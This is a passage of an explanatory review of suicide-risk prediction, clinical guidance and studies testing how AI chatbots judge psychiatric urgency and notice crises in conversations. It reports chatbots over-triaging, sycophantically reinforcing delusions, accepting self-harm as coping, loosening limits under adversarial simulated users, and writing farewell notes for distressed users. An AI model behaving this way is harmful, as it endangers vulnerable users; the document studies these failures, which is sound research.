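Prediction is even harder over short periods, which are the ones that matter when someone is writing to a chatbot. Teismann and colleagues modelled predictions for patients who had just left psychiatric hospital, using accuracy figures from Large and colleagues. There would be about 77 false alarms for every correct prediction of suicide over a year, and about 4,600 over a day. The model assumed the same accuracy for both periods, so the difference comes only from the smaller number of suicides in a day. A test based on what someone is saying now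 might be more accurate over a day than over a year, but it would need to be vastly more accurate to make up for the smaller number of suicides.

Recognising a current crisis is more likely to work than predicting a future one, because the base rate is higher and the evidence is in the conversation. A model can recognise a plain statement of intent without predicting what the user will do. It could plausibly reach a much higher specificity than any health-record algorithm, though the percentages in the table are illustrative and do not measure any product.

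Even the best reader of conversations would miss some people at risk of suicide. Teismann and colleagues report that 50 to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell anyone, and that 11 to 17% of people who attempted suicide said they had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand.

### What NICE recommends instead of scores

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidance for England. Its guideline *Self-harm* (2022) covers people of any age who have harmed themselves, and it applies to schools, charities and the criminal justice system as well as hospitals. It tells staff not to use risk tools or scales to predict future suicide or self-harm, or to decide who should get treatment or be discharged. It also rules out sorting people into low, medium and high risk for either purpose.

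One reason for this advice is that a risk rating can affect the care someone gets. People rated low risk may get little or no follow-up, though many of those who die by suicide had that rating. A high rating may lead to restrictions on movement or delays to other treatment, though very few people who receive one will die by suicide. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* summarises a study in which most scales predicted no better than the simpler method of asking clinicians or patients for their own ratings, and some did considerably worse.

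NICE recommends that a mental health professional carry out a psychosocial assessment, rather than use a score, as soon as possible after each episode of self-harm. The professional builds a working relationship with the person, tries to understand with them why it happened, and makes sure they get the care they need. The assessment focuses on the person's needs and how to keep them safe, now and later. A family doctor who makes the assessment must also provide the first aftercare within 48 hours, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Self-harm* (2022).

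The ban on scores rests on less evidence than its firm wording suggests. Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that NICE based this advice on a review of only two studies. The much larger review by Spittal and colleagues has since supported the advice, although the five better models that Seyedsalehi and colleagues identified may deserve an exception if further tests confirm their results. The case for assessing everyone's needs depends only partly on that dispute, because some help is cheap and harmless enough to offer to everyone in a high-risk group. Even Nock and colleagues, who favour prediction models, say that no model would be needed to decide which of their emergency patients should get a safety plan.

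Teismann and colleagues suggest basing care on how severe a person's present state is, rather than on a prediction of what will happen. Clinicians assess how often suicidal thoughts come, how intense and controllable they are, and whether there is intent, a plan or preparation, then provide more care as severity increases. A doctor treats severe chest pain urgently without first calculating whether the patient will die, and the same reasoning can apply to a person with a suicide plan. At an Australian service that replaced risk categories with an approach based on severity and needs, 35% fewer people returned after a suicide attempt, although other changes at the service may have contributed.

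This approach still has a statistical problem, because most people in a severe state will not die by suicide, and some who do will have seemed less severe. Clinicians therefore still need good reasons for any forced intervention. They also disagree about how severe written cases are. But the approach suits an assistant better than prediction, since it focuses on what the user is saying and planning now. A company that used chat logs to give every user a standing suicide-risk score would be adopting a practice that NICE rejects, in a population where suicide is much rarer than among people who have just harmed themselves.

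### Asking directly

A person who is unsure what someone means can ask. Research suggests that asking about suicide does not plant the idea, as people have long feared it might. In *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (2005), Gould and colleagues tested this with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. They randomly assigned classes to a first survey with or without questions about suicide, then gave every student a second survey with those questions two days later. Students who had already answered the questions were no more distressed than the others, and a similar share reported suicidal thoughts since the first survey (4.7%, compared with 3.9% of the others). Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014), and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal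 thoughts after people were asked.

Many suicidal patients also want someone to talk with them in detail about these thoughts, according to Teismann and colleagues. Software may make it easier for them to disclose such thoughts. Nock and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients were often more willing to disclose sensitive matters to a computer questionnaire than to a clinician, and Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she had not told her therapist. But in the studies that tested whether asking about suicide causes harm, researchers or clinicians asked the questions, in settings where people expected questions about their health. A user who is asked about suicide while fixing a spreadsheet may find the question confusing or insulting, even if it does no lasting harm.

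Asking flagged users a direct question can also raise the share of flags that are correct, because it works as a second test on a group where crisis is already much more common. The detector with 99% specificity flagged 1,425 users correctly and 9,985 wrongly. If the assistant asks all of them whether they are thinking of killing themselves, and 80% of those in crisis and 5% of the others say yes, then 1,140 of the yes answers come from users in crisis and about 499 from users who are not. The share of correct flags rises from 12.5% to about 70%. The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the errors of the two tests are independent.

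The drawback is that 285 people in crisis answer no. If the assistant took that answer as proof of safety, it would be falsely reassured, just as clinicians can be by a low-risk rating. It would do better to stay attentive and return to the subject if later messages gave it reason to.

Hospitals have tried a similar sequence, in which software selects the patients whom doctors should ask about suicide. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee (VUMC, 2025) tested a suicide-risk model in three neurology clinics. Doctors assessed the patient's suicide risk in 42% of cases when an alert interrupted their work, compared with 4% when the same information was only in the patient's chart. A flag that is easy to ignore may therefore have little effect. It is much less clear whether such systems reduce suicide attempts, because few studies have measured this. Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues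 (2025) note this gap in *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* and plan to measure suicide attempts in their own trial.

### Screening is not enough

ED-SAFE, the best-known test of how to respond to a positive answer, followed 1,376 adults at eight American emergency departments who had recently attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts (Miller and colleagues, *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*, 2017). The departments first gave their usual care, then began asking every patient about suicide, and finally added brief help for those at risk. This help was a further assessment by the emergency doctor, written safety-planning material, and a series of phone calls over the following year to the patient and, where possible, to someone close to them.

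Over 12 months, 23% of patients attempted suicide under usual care, 22% when the departments added only screening, and 18% when they also added the brief help. Total attempts were about 30% lower with the added help than under usual care, a borderline statistically significant difference. Because the phases ran one after another and the researchers did not randomise patients, other changes over those years could explain part of the result. Still, Teismann and colleagues cite other studies in which brief safety planning reduced repeat attempts, including in emergency departments, so the benefit is plausible.

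The screening-only phase is the more discouraging result for an assistant. Those departments had trained staff on site and still saw almost no change when they asked more people about suicide. Results improved when staff also gave patients a plan and kept phoning them after they went home. A general assistant that recognises a crisis and shows a helpline number doesn't provide that plan or those follow-up calls.

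## How accurately do general models judge urgency when given all the facts?

To match its response to a user's need, an assistant must judge how soon the user needs help. Researchers usually test this with vignettes, which are short invented cases. In the simplest version, the model gets every relevant fact in one message and chooses a level of urgency. This measures its judgement separately from its ability to gather information, though few real users describe their situation so completely.

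### Fifteen chatbots and 112 cases

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues ran such a test on psychiatric cases. They tested 15 models from eight companies, including several versions each of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They used four levels of urgency: routine (self-care or an appointment already booked), intermediate (assessment within a week), urgent (assessment within 24 to 48 hours) and emergency (assessment now).

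Two psychiatrists on the team chose 28 combinations of a condition and a danger, such as depression in a parent with young children, or mania that threatens someone's finances and reputation. GPT-5.4 wrote a case for each combination at each of the four urgency levels, 112 in total. A separate run of the same model checked the cases, and one of the psychiatrists then read them all and rejected none. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each case into a message, typically about 560 words long, from the person affected or a worried relative. The message ended by asking whether the person affected needed medical help and how soon. The chatbot had to pick one urgency level and could not ask questions.

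The chatbots recognised most emergencies, but rated 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%) as less urgent than they were. The confidence interval is wide (1.8% to 15.9%) because the trials reuse the same 28 cases. In all 23 trials the chatbot chose "urgent", so it still told the person to be assessed within two days.

Accuracy was 94.4% for emergencies, 52.4% for urgent cases, 46.2% for routine cases and 19.6% for intermediate ones. Random guessing would get 25% right, and nine of the 15 chatbots did worse than that on the intermediate cases. Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 overstated the urgency, mostly by one level. This tendency helps explain the high score on emergencies, since a chatbot that called every case an emergency would get all the real emergencies right.

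The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overrate urgency more often. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 caught all 28 emergencies but chose the right urgency level less than half the time overall. Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick accounted for 14 of the 23 misses. But Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only one emergency and got 26 of the 28 routine cases right, so a model can catch nearly all emergencies without overrating most routine cases. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones from the same company.

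None of the 23 misses involved a case whose main danger was suicide. The case that chatbots missed most often, seven times out of 15, was a person with severe panic disorder who had hardly eaten for five days and could not stay safe without supervision. Five chatbots underestimated the urgency of a case involving a dementia patient with delirium, and two did so for an architect with psychotic mania who was selling off his assets. The researchers read the chatbots' stated reasons and found that they often described the person's collapse accurately, but chose the lower level because the person was not suicidal or violent. This is worrying because an assistant also has to recognise psychosis and mania, which can put people in serious danger without any wish to die.

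The chatbots also rated their own confidence, and the ratings were high for all 23 misses, so a developer could not have used them to flag those cases for a second check.

### How far clinicians agree

In all these figures, the "correct" level is the one that GPT-5.4 was told to write the case for. As an independent check, Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate the case summaries, with five to eight ratings per case. On average, two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level 63.1% of the time, only slightly more often than a clinician and a chatbot did (58.2%).

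Clinicians agreed less about the intermediate and urgent cases than about the routine and emergency ones, so some of the chatbots' apparent errors in the middle of the scale may reflect real doubt about the right answer. The clinicians also leaned towards more urgent care than the case writers had intended. They reached at least 75% agreement on 11 of the 28 cases written as intermediate, and for five of those 11 they agreed on "urgent".

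The chatbots look less overcautious when judged by clinicians' labels than by the original ones. Across the cases with a clear consensus, the over-triage rate was 23.1% by the clinicians' labels, compared with 36.1% by the original labels. Missed emergencies were somewhat more common by the clinicians' labels, at 8.1%. Intermediate cases remained the hardest, with 28.9% accuracy, but only six cases had a clear consensus at that level.

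The researchers recruited the 50 clinicians online and checked their medical licences, but recorded a specialty for only 12, one of whom was a psychiatrist. The clinicians spent less than two minutes on each case. A panel of psychiatrists with more time might agree more often, though OpenAI's clinicians, who were judging model replies, agreed only 71 to 77% of the time. Microsoft paid for the ratings and employs two of the study's authors, but the study did not test Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

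### Good ordering, badly placed cut-offs

To choose an urgency level, a model has to judge how serious a case is compared with others and where one level ends and the next begins. A chatbot that ranked all 112 cases correctly could still mislabel most of them if it set its cut-offs too low.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots were about equally good at ranking cases by urgency, and differed mainly in where they put the cut-offs between urgency levels. They measured ranking with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The chatbots all scored between 0.785 and 0.867, while their accuracy ranged from about 42% to 72%.

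A developer can correct a misplaced cut-off without retraining the model. For example, if a chatbot usually says "urgent" when the case is intermediate, the developer can read its "urgent" as "intermediate". The researchers worked out the best set of such corrections for each chatbot, without allowing any correction to reverse the order of the urgency levels. They then applied the corrections to the chatbots' answers to new messages that GPT-5.4 had written about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2% across the 13 chatbots still available, and none of them caught fewer emergencies.

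The new messages described the same 112 cases, so we don't know how well the corrections would work on unfamiliar ones. We also couldn't tell from the emergency figure whether some urgent cases had dropped too low. Still, a model that ranks cases well by urgency but sets its cut-offs badly is much easier to fix than one that can't distinguish a crisis from ordinary distress.

Instructions can also move the cut-offs. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) told models how serious a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary escalation, and capable models adjusted their triage advice accordingly. A developer can therefore make the same model more or less cautious by changing its instructions.

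### What the error rates mean for 1,000 messages

A quarter of the cases in the test were emergencies. An assistant would see a much smaller share, so the balance of errors would be different. The table applies the study's error rates to 1,000 messages about mental health, in a hypothetical mix where 90% are routine.

| True level | Messages | Share over-triaged | Over-triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
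| Routine | 900 | 53.8% | about 484 | cannot happen |
| Intermediate | 60 | 80.4% | about 48 | 0 |
| Urgent | 30 | 47.6% | about 14 | 0 |
| Emergency | 10 | cannot happen | cannot happen | 0.55 |
| All | 1,000 | about 55% | about 547 | 0.55 |

The chatbot would rate about 547 of the 1,000 messages as more urgent than they are and miss about one emergency in 18. With ten emergencies in every 1,000 messages, it would miss one emergency in roughly every 1,800 messages.

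Most of the over-triage would be mild. Judging by the size of the errors in the study, about 450 of the 547 would have routine problems and be advised to see someone within a week. The chatbot would tell about 27 people to seek emergency help immediately, and nine or ten of them would need it. So roughly two in three of its emergency recommendations would be false alarms, even though it catches about 94% of emergencies. Suicide prediction shows the same pattern because suicide is also rare.

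The vignettes also differ from ordinary chats, because each one describes a person with a psychiatric or related problem and asks directly whether they need medical help. The rates therefore don't measure how often a model would mistake a novelist's draft for a crisis, or miss a real crisis in a request about a cover letter.

### The ChatGPT Health study

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in a better-known study of medical triage, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They tested ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI says is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI launched it on 7 January 2026. The researchers began testing it two days later and published their results in *Nature Medicine* in February.

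Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, mostly about physical illness, from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added objective findings such as blood results or vital signs. The researchers then created 16 variants of each version, for a total of 960 prompts, by changing the patient's race and sex, adding a potentially misleading remark from someone else (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious), or mentioning an obstacle to getting care. For each prompt, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. Three doctors had independently set the correct answers, with very high agreement.

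ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%). It overestimated the urgency in 64.8% of its responses for patients who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department. It was most accurate on the middle levels of urgency, where chatbots did worst in the psychiatric test.

The 51.6% comes from 64 responses to variants of four vignettes, which covered only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the researchers tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee pointed out that changing the patient's details had little effect on the answers, so the model had not really faced 960 separate tests.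 The study shows that ChatGPT Health handled two illnesses badly in January 2026, particularly asthma, but the 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

### When did the crisis notice appear?

The same study's finding about suicide received less attention but bears more directly on crisis recognition. ChatGPT Health could show a banner linking to the 988 crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote seven scenarios about people with suicidal thoughts, again with and without objective findings, and ran 16 variants of each of the 14 resulting vignettes. The banner appeared for only four vignettes. It appeared in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

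One vignette described a 27-year-old who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had a method in mind. When the message contained only his symptoms and history, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When it also contained normal blood results, the banner never appeared, although he was in just as much danger. The model's written advice in both cases was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so the banner's appearance did not depend on how urgent the model judged the case to be.

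The banner also appeared more reliably for a person who had not thought about how they would end their life than for people who had, although a clinician would normally worry more about the second group. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that users can't learn when to rely on a safeguard this unpredictable.

This result also rests on a small number of invented cases, but it held up in further testing. The researchers' first draft had only two such scenarios, and the problem had appeared in just one, so a referee asked them to test more. The five scenarios they added showed that the banner was unreliable even without blood results, so those results were not the whole explanation. OpenAI may have changed the banner since January, but the finding shows why a good score for the underlying model isn't enough to tell us that a product will respond well to a crisis.

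### The dispute over missed emergencies

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of real performance. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that their test was, if anything, too easy, because real users give less complete information than a clinician's vignette. Both sides seem partly right, since users do leave things out, but in an ordinary chat the assistant can ask about them.

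Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the effect of question format by giving six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google one variant of each of the 60 vignettes. With the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D, the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the messages in a patient's words, the rate was 21% if the models had to give a letter and 50% if they could answer freely.

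Every free answer that counted as a miss still told the patient to see a doctor soon, so the answers were less alarming than the 50% suggests. A typical reply to the ketoacidosis case said to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The scoring rules counted this as "within 24 to 48 hours" because they ignored conditional advice. A physician who reviewed 23 of the models' answers rated 20 as safe, and did not share the original authors' view that the asthma case needed the emergency department.

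An earlier version of this paper claimed that natural questions and answers restore the models' performance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew that general claim after a fuller replication didn't support it. They now conclude that the format strongly affects the measured error rate, and that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored. They also did not test ChatGPT Health, so they have not shown that its 51.6% was wrong. In the original data for the variants they used, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one emergency out of four. Four responses are too few for a confident comparison, but this result is a fairer match for their 17% than the 51.6% is.

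### Why the results differ

The two main studies tested different kinds of system. Weilnhammer and colleagues sent messages directly to the underlying models, without the instructions and safety features that a company adds to its app. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the finished product, which ran on a smaller version of GPT-5. Using the same benchmark, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that looks up medical sources, under-triaged only 12.5% of emergencies. The results evidently depend a great deal on which system is tested, even when the cases are identical.

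Both studies made the chatbot choose one of four triage levels, so the question format explains less of the difference between their results than the debate over it might suggest. When Weilnhammer and colleagues instead asked for a one-sentence recommendation, without mentioning triage levels, the models caught 96.2% of emergencies and still overestimated urgency far more often than they underestimated it.

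Adding objective data raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly by reducing over-triage of patients who could stay at home. It did not help with emergencies, where under-triage was slightly higher with the data, though the difference could easily be chance. For OpenEvidence, the same kind of data cut missed emergencies from 25% to zero. Such data can seldom help with psychiatric triage, because no blood test detects suicidal intent, and normal results may even lead a system to give less weight to what the person has said.

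The emergencies also differed. Many of the psychiatric ones were dramatic, such as a confused old man wandering on a main road in freezing weather, whereas the asthma patient could still speak in full sentences. General models seem to do well when the danger is plain and less well when they have to infer that someone's condition is getting worse. Both studies contain examples, including the panic case in one and the asthma case in the other.

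Newer models showed a third pattern on respiratory questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, while all three over-triaged in only 5 to 7% of all responses. General models therefore do not consistently over-triage, and a company cannot assume that its assistant will err on the safe side. It has to test the finished product on the kinds of crisis its users bring.

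### Missing facts and what users do next

Neither of the main studies let the chatbot ask a question, though in a real conversation asking would often be sensible. In the free-form answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 60% made the advice depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient at least one direct question. A single-message test has to score that opening question as if it were the final advice. Tests over several turns can show whether a model asks for the right facts and revises its advice when it gets them.

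Good advice also has to reach the user and affect what they do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave members of the public medical scenarios and had them consult a chatbot. Riddle (2026) reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that only 43% of participants made the right decision about what to do next, such as whether to go to the emergency room. OpenAI responded that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the problems.

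The participants often did not know which details mattered. Two of them described the same life-threatening condition to a chatbot. One mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had" and was advised to go to the emergency room, while the other left that out and was advised to take aspirin and stay at home.

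## How well do general models notice a crisis inside a longer conversation?

Unlike the two people who described the same headache, someone in crisis may not ask about their health at all. Suppose a man spends an evening asking a chatbot how to close a savings account, which charities rehome old dogs, and how to word a letter to his brother. Each request is ordinary, but together they could mean that he is moving abroad or that he plans to die, and nothing he has written shows which. The psychiatric vignettes put the relevant facts in one place and ended with a question about urgency. In a real chat, the model has to gather those facts from across the conversation and consider urgency without being asked, while also answering the user's requests.

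Within one conversation, the model can normally access the earlier messages because the software feeds it the exchange again each time it writes a reply. Its difficulty is usually connecting the signs of a crisis across those messages. A new conversation starts without the old one unless the company has built a way to carry information over.

The model's own replies are also part of the text it reads. If it has spent 30 messages praising a discovery that a user made while going without sleep, a sensible next reply has to contradict most of what it wrote, and its trained tendency to agree makes that less likely. This may make psychosis and mania harder to notice than suicidal intent, because the user may never write a sentence as plain as "I want to die".

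*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research mostly measured either general therapeutic quality or the detection of a crisis in a single message. The Seattle company mpathic did include longer conversations in its clinician-led tests of six major models. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide, but struggled when the risk was subtle or unfolded over a long conversation.

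### The same model at 99% and at 60%

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model released with different safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. In the single-turn test on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic sent the model requests that might indicate risk, in seven languages, and 99.3% of its replies did not facilitate harm.

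For the multi-turn test, Anthropic's policy experts wrote a persona, aims and tactics for each simulated user, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote that user's messages. Only 60% of conversations passed, meaning that the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

That result is for the model alone, as developers get it through Anthropic's programming interface (API) before adding anything. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, the model also receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions given before the user writes. With a near-final version of that prompt, 94% of conversations passed. Anthropic reports the same tests for its other recent models.

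| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.7% | 54% (± 14) | not on claude.ai |

The margins of error are too wide to rank these models. If they are 95% intervals, Fable 5.1's are about as wide as 45 to 50 independent conversations would produce. With so few conversations, even Fable 5's perfect score on claude.ai would be compatible with a true failure rate of around 6%. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also appear to be two forms of one model, so the four-point gap between their scores is probably noise. The effect of the system prompt is much too large to dismiss as noise, and it appears in all four models that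 Anthropic tested both with and without the prompt.

The larger number of replies in a conversation explains only a little of why conversations fail more often. If every reply had an independent 0.7% chance of being harmful, a conversation with ten replies would pass about 93% of the time, and it would take more than 70 replies to bring the pass rate down to 60%. The tests also differ in what counts as a pass, since a reply can avoid facilitating harm and still be inappropriate. In addition, the simulated users were trying to steer the model towards a bad outcome. We therefore can't work out from the two scores how much of the drop comes from length alone.

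Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts and found that, across several kinds of risk, the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user intended, and sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. In the conversations about suicide and self-harm, it was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, and to distinguish those thoughts from an urge to self-harm without wanting to die. But it tended to implicitly accept that self-harm works as a way of coping, and it sometimes agreed with users' fears about seeking help.

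These remarks always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and pointed the user towards other people. A model can evidently notice the danger and still respond badly, so the 60% is probably a low estimate of how often it notices.

Before launch, Anthropic added wording to the claude.ai prompt to stop the model describing self-harm as effective, even when the user insists that it is. The company says this partly fixed the problem. If it used the same scenarios to find the weaknesses and check the improved prompt, the 94% figure may be somewhat too high. But the test left out other safeguards that Anthropic runs in production, which may catch some of the remaining failures.

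Anthropic encourages developers who build on the API to add comparable protections. Someone using the same model in a homework app therefore relies on that app's developer to have added them.

Claude models have scored close to the maximum on single-message tests for several generations. On requests involving clear risk, Anthropic reported appropriate responses 97.2% of the time for Opus 4.1 and between 98.6% and 99.3% for the three 4.5 models. In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had regressed in some of their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with the problem. A developer who looked only at the single-message scores would have had little reason to make those updates.

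### Help with the task in hand

Transluce's simulated conversations are closer to the case of the man with the old dog. Transluce paired 157 simulated users with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The conversations averaged about 20 messages.

Automated judges scored them for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other half are less clear-cut, and Transluce identified them during the evaluation.

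The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they did more than older ones to connect users with human support. They also reinforced delusions and mania much less often, in about 2 to 36% of conversations depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, because their developers no longer offer them in consumer apps. They may have behaved differently in the apps, with those safeguards in place.

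Many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task, such as when it helps with suicide fiction or, occasionally, farewell notes. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" a user's distress in such requests. She also said that during the research a friend showed her suicide fiction Claude had been writing, which included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

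Poor detection can't be the whole explanation. Transluce also found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same response, as when a model urges the user to seek support and then writes the farewell note they asked for. The model has noticed the distress but handles the request no differently. Whether it should refuse is a harder question. A test that only checked for a helpline number would count the reply as a success.

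Transluce found that, apart from the banners showing crisis resources, models were not generally safer in consumer apps than through the API. Anthropic, however, found that its consumer prompt raised its pass rate from 60% to 94%. These findings may both be right, because Transluce was generalising across companies and behaviours, while Anthropic tested its own prompt on one subject. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that other companies' apps make up for a weak underlying model. Transluce has published its transcripts, so other researchers can look for the cause.

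In October, Scale AI, which makes training data and tests for AI developers, reported another kind of failure. In about 35% of the test conversations in its DistressBench study, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the user's distress but did not suggest resources such as a suicide hotline. Voss (2026) reports this figure in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, a title that mistakenly applies it to chatbots instead of conversations. Voss adds that the problem was worst in multi-turn conversations, where models resorted to sympathetic language. Nix (2026) reported the same pattern four days earlier in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, but probably from the same study, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

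An assistant can sometimes be right to leave out a referral. Someone who has just said they rang the helpline last night may need the assistant to ask how the call went. But such cases seem unlikely to account for over a third of conversations, and the result suggests that better recognition alone would not be enough.

### Does caution grow or fade as the chat goes on?

SIM-VAIL, an auditing method published in *Nature Medicine* as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), scores individual turns, so it can show when a conversation went wrong, which a single score for the whole conversation cannot. The researchers ran 810 conversations with 30 simulated user profiles, each with a particular psychiatric vulnerability and aim for the conversation, and collected more than 90,000 ratings on 13 kinds of clinical risk. Clinicians also rated material in a separate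 validation study.

An average of over 110 ratings per conversation lets a developer check whether the risk built up gradually or came from one bad reply. The range of profiles also matters, because an answer that is safe for one person may not be safe for another. Energetic encouragement might help someone with depression leave the house but worsen someone else's mania.

Studies differ on how models' responses change over a conversation. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite the user to keep talking as signs of suicidal thoughts or behaviour accumulated. The model responded to those signs, but by moving away from what clinicians recommend. Judd and colleagues warn that a user may feel dismissed or abandoned. They suggest only tentatively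 that other models behave the same way.

Long conversations do not always weaken a model's safeguards. When researchers simulated a user with signs of delusion, the models that scored higher on safety became more cautious as the chats went on, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User To Test Chatbot Safety*. The newest GPT model and Claude were the safest, and Grok and Gemini did worst. But caution is not always good care. With a delusional user, it can mean declining to build on the belief while staying in the conversation. The growing reserve that Judd and colleagues saw, however, could leave a suicidal user with nobody to talk to.

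DelusionEval uses records of real users instead of a simulated user. It draws on 589 conversation histories, with 12,591 messages in all, from the transcripts of 18 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. It gives a model one of these histories and evaluates the model's reply to the next message. Some of the behaviours linked to delusions have become less common.

This method is realistic because the delusions developed as they do in life, and the histories include the earlier chatbot's encouragement. But 18 people are a small sample, however many histories they supply, and all of them had already come to harm. The tested model also has to continue a conversation in which another chatbot wrote the earlier replies. DelusionEval is therefore a good test of whether a model can pull back after a conversation has gone wrong, but a poor test of whether the model would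 have let that happen.

### Notes from one chat to the next

If the man with the dog asked his three questions in three separate chats, even a model that understood each chat perfectly on its own would miss the connection. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's answer to this problem. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier conversations that may be relevant to a serious danger. ChatGPT can then use these notes in a later conversation.

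Suppose a user tells ChatGPT on Monday that he has been thinking about ending his life, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask for help with a goodbye message to his colleagues. He would seem to be changing jobs unless ChatGPT had a note from Monday's chat, which would give it a reason to ask whether he is still thinking about suicide.

OpenAI says it keeps the notes only for a limited time, but doesn't say how long, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The notes are separate from the general memory that personalises ChatGPT's answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much of the past to consider and for how long.

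The company reports gains in its own tests of difficult cases. Within long single conversations, where the model relies on updated training rather than a note from another chat, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

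These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give the rates before or after the change. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. In the first case, the model would still handle most of the difficult conversations badly.

OpenAI also had the notes scored in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying, because a mistake in a note can affect later, unrelated chats. If a note confused a novelist with her character, ChatGPT might be oddly careful with her the next day, and she wouldn't know why. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. This is reassuring about most users, but it is weak evidence about the few whose notes are wrong.

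A note about what someone said last week is easier to defend than a standing suicide-risk score, which would go against NICE's advice. It also gives the assistant some of the personal history that most AI systems lack, such as a past attempt the user has mentioned. So far, though, the work covers only self-harm, suicide and harm to others. It was not aimed at mania that builds over two weeks of separate chats, for example about a business plan.

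### What simulated users can and cannot show

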